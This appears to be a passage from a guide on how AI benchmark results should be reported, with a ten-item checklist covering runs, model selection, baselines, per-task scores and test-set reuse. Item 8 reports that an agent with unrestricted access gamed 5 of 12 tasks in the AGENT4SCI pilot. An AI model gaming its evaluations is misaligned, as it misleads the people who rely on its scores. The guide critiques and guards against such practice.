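Some benchmarks rely on developers' promises not to look at the test items. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, would publish all 600 of its items and ask developers not to look at 180 of them while building their systems. Anyone could then check a result, but nobody could verify that a developer had not looked at the 180 items, and the planners expect the published answers to end up in training data eventually.

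### What a report should state

1. **The number of runs, how they became one number, and their spread.** In the example with five runs, the same agent could score anything from 80.0% to 82.3%.
2. **Who chose the final model, and on which data.** In EvoPolicyGym the server chose it on 16 hidden cases, so the result does not measure the agent's own judgement.
3. **Failed and repeated runs.** TML-bench's medians leave out failures, and only the success rates reveal them.
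4. **The number of independent test cases.** Wahi's gain of 10.5 points sounds different as two cases out of 19.
5. **How the researchers picked the baseline.** The best of Strategist's 108 baselines by test score could have looked several points better than it was.
6. **Results for each task, and the formula that combines them.** Two benchmarks supplied more than half of Claude Opus's average in AGENT4SCI, and a scaling mistake decided first place in the maintenance competition.
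7. **For a rank, the date, the number of entrants and the uncertainty.** In the virtual cell contest, 190 mostly weak teams make every good rank look better as a percentage.
8. **What the agent could see, and who calculated the score.** An agent with access to everything gamed 5 of 12 tasks in the AGENT4SCI pilot. This item includes any test feedback, which was at the centre of the MLE-bench dispute.
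9. **The validation score next to the test score.** The planning track's drop of 11.3 points would be invisible in a report that gave only one of them.
10. **Earlier use of the test set.** The extra instructions in AGENT4SCI came from studying runs on the same benchmarks that later measured their benefit.
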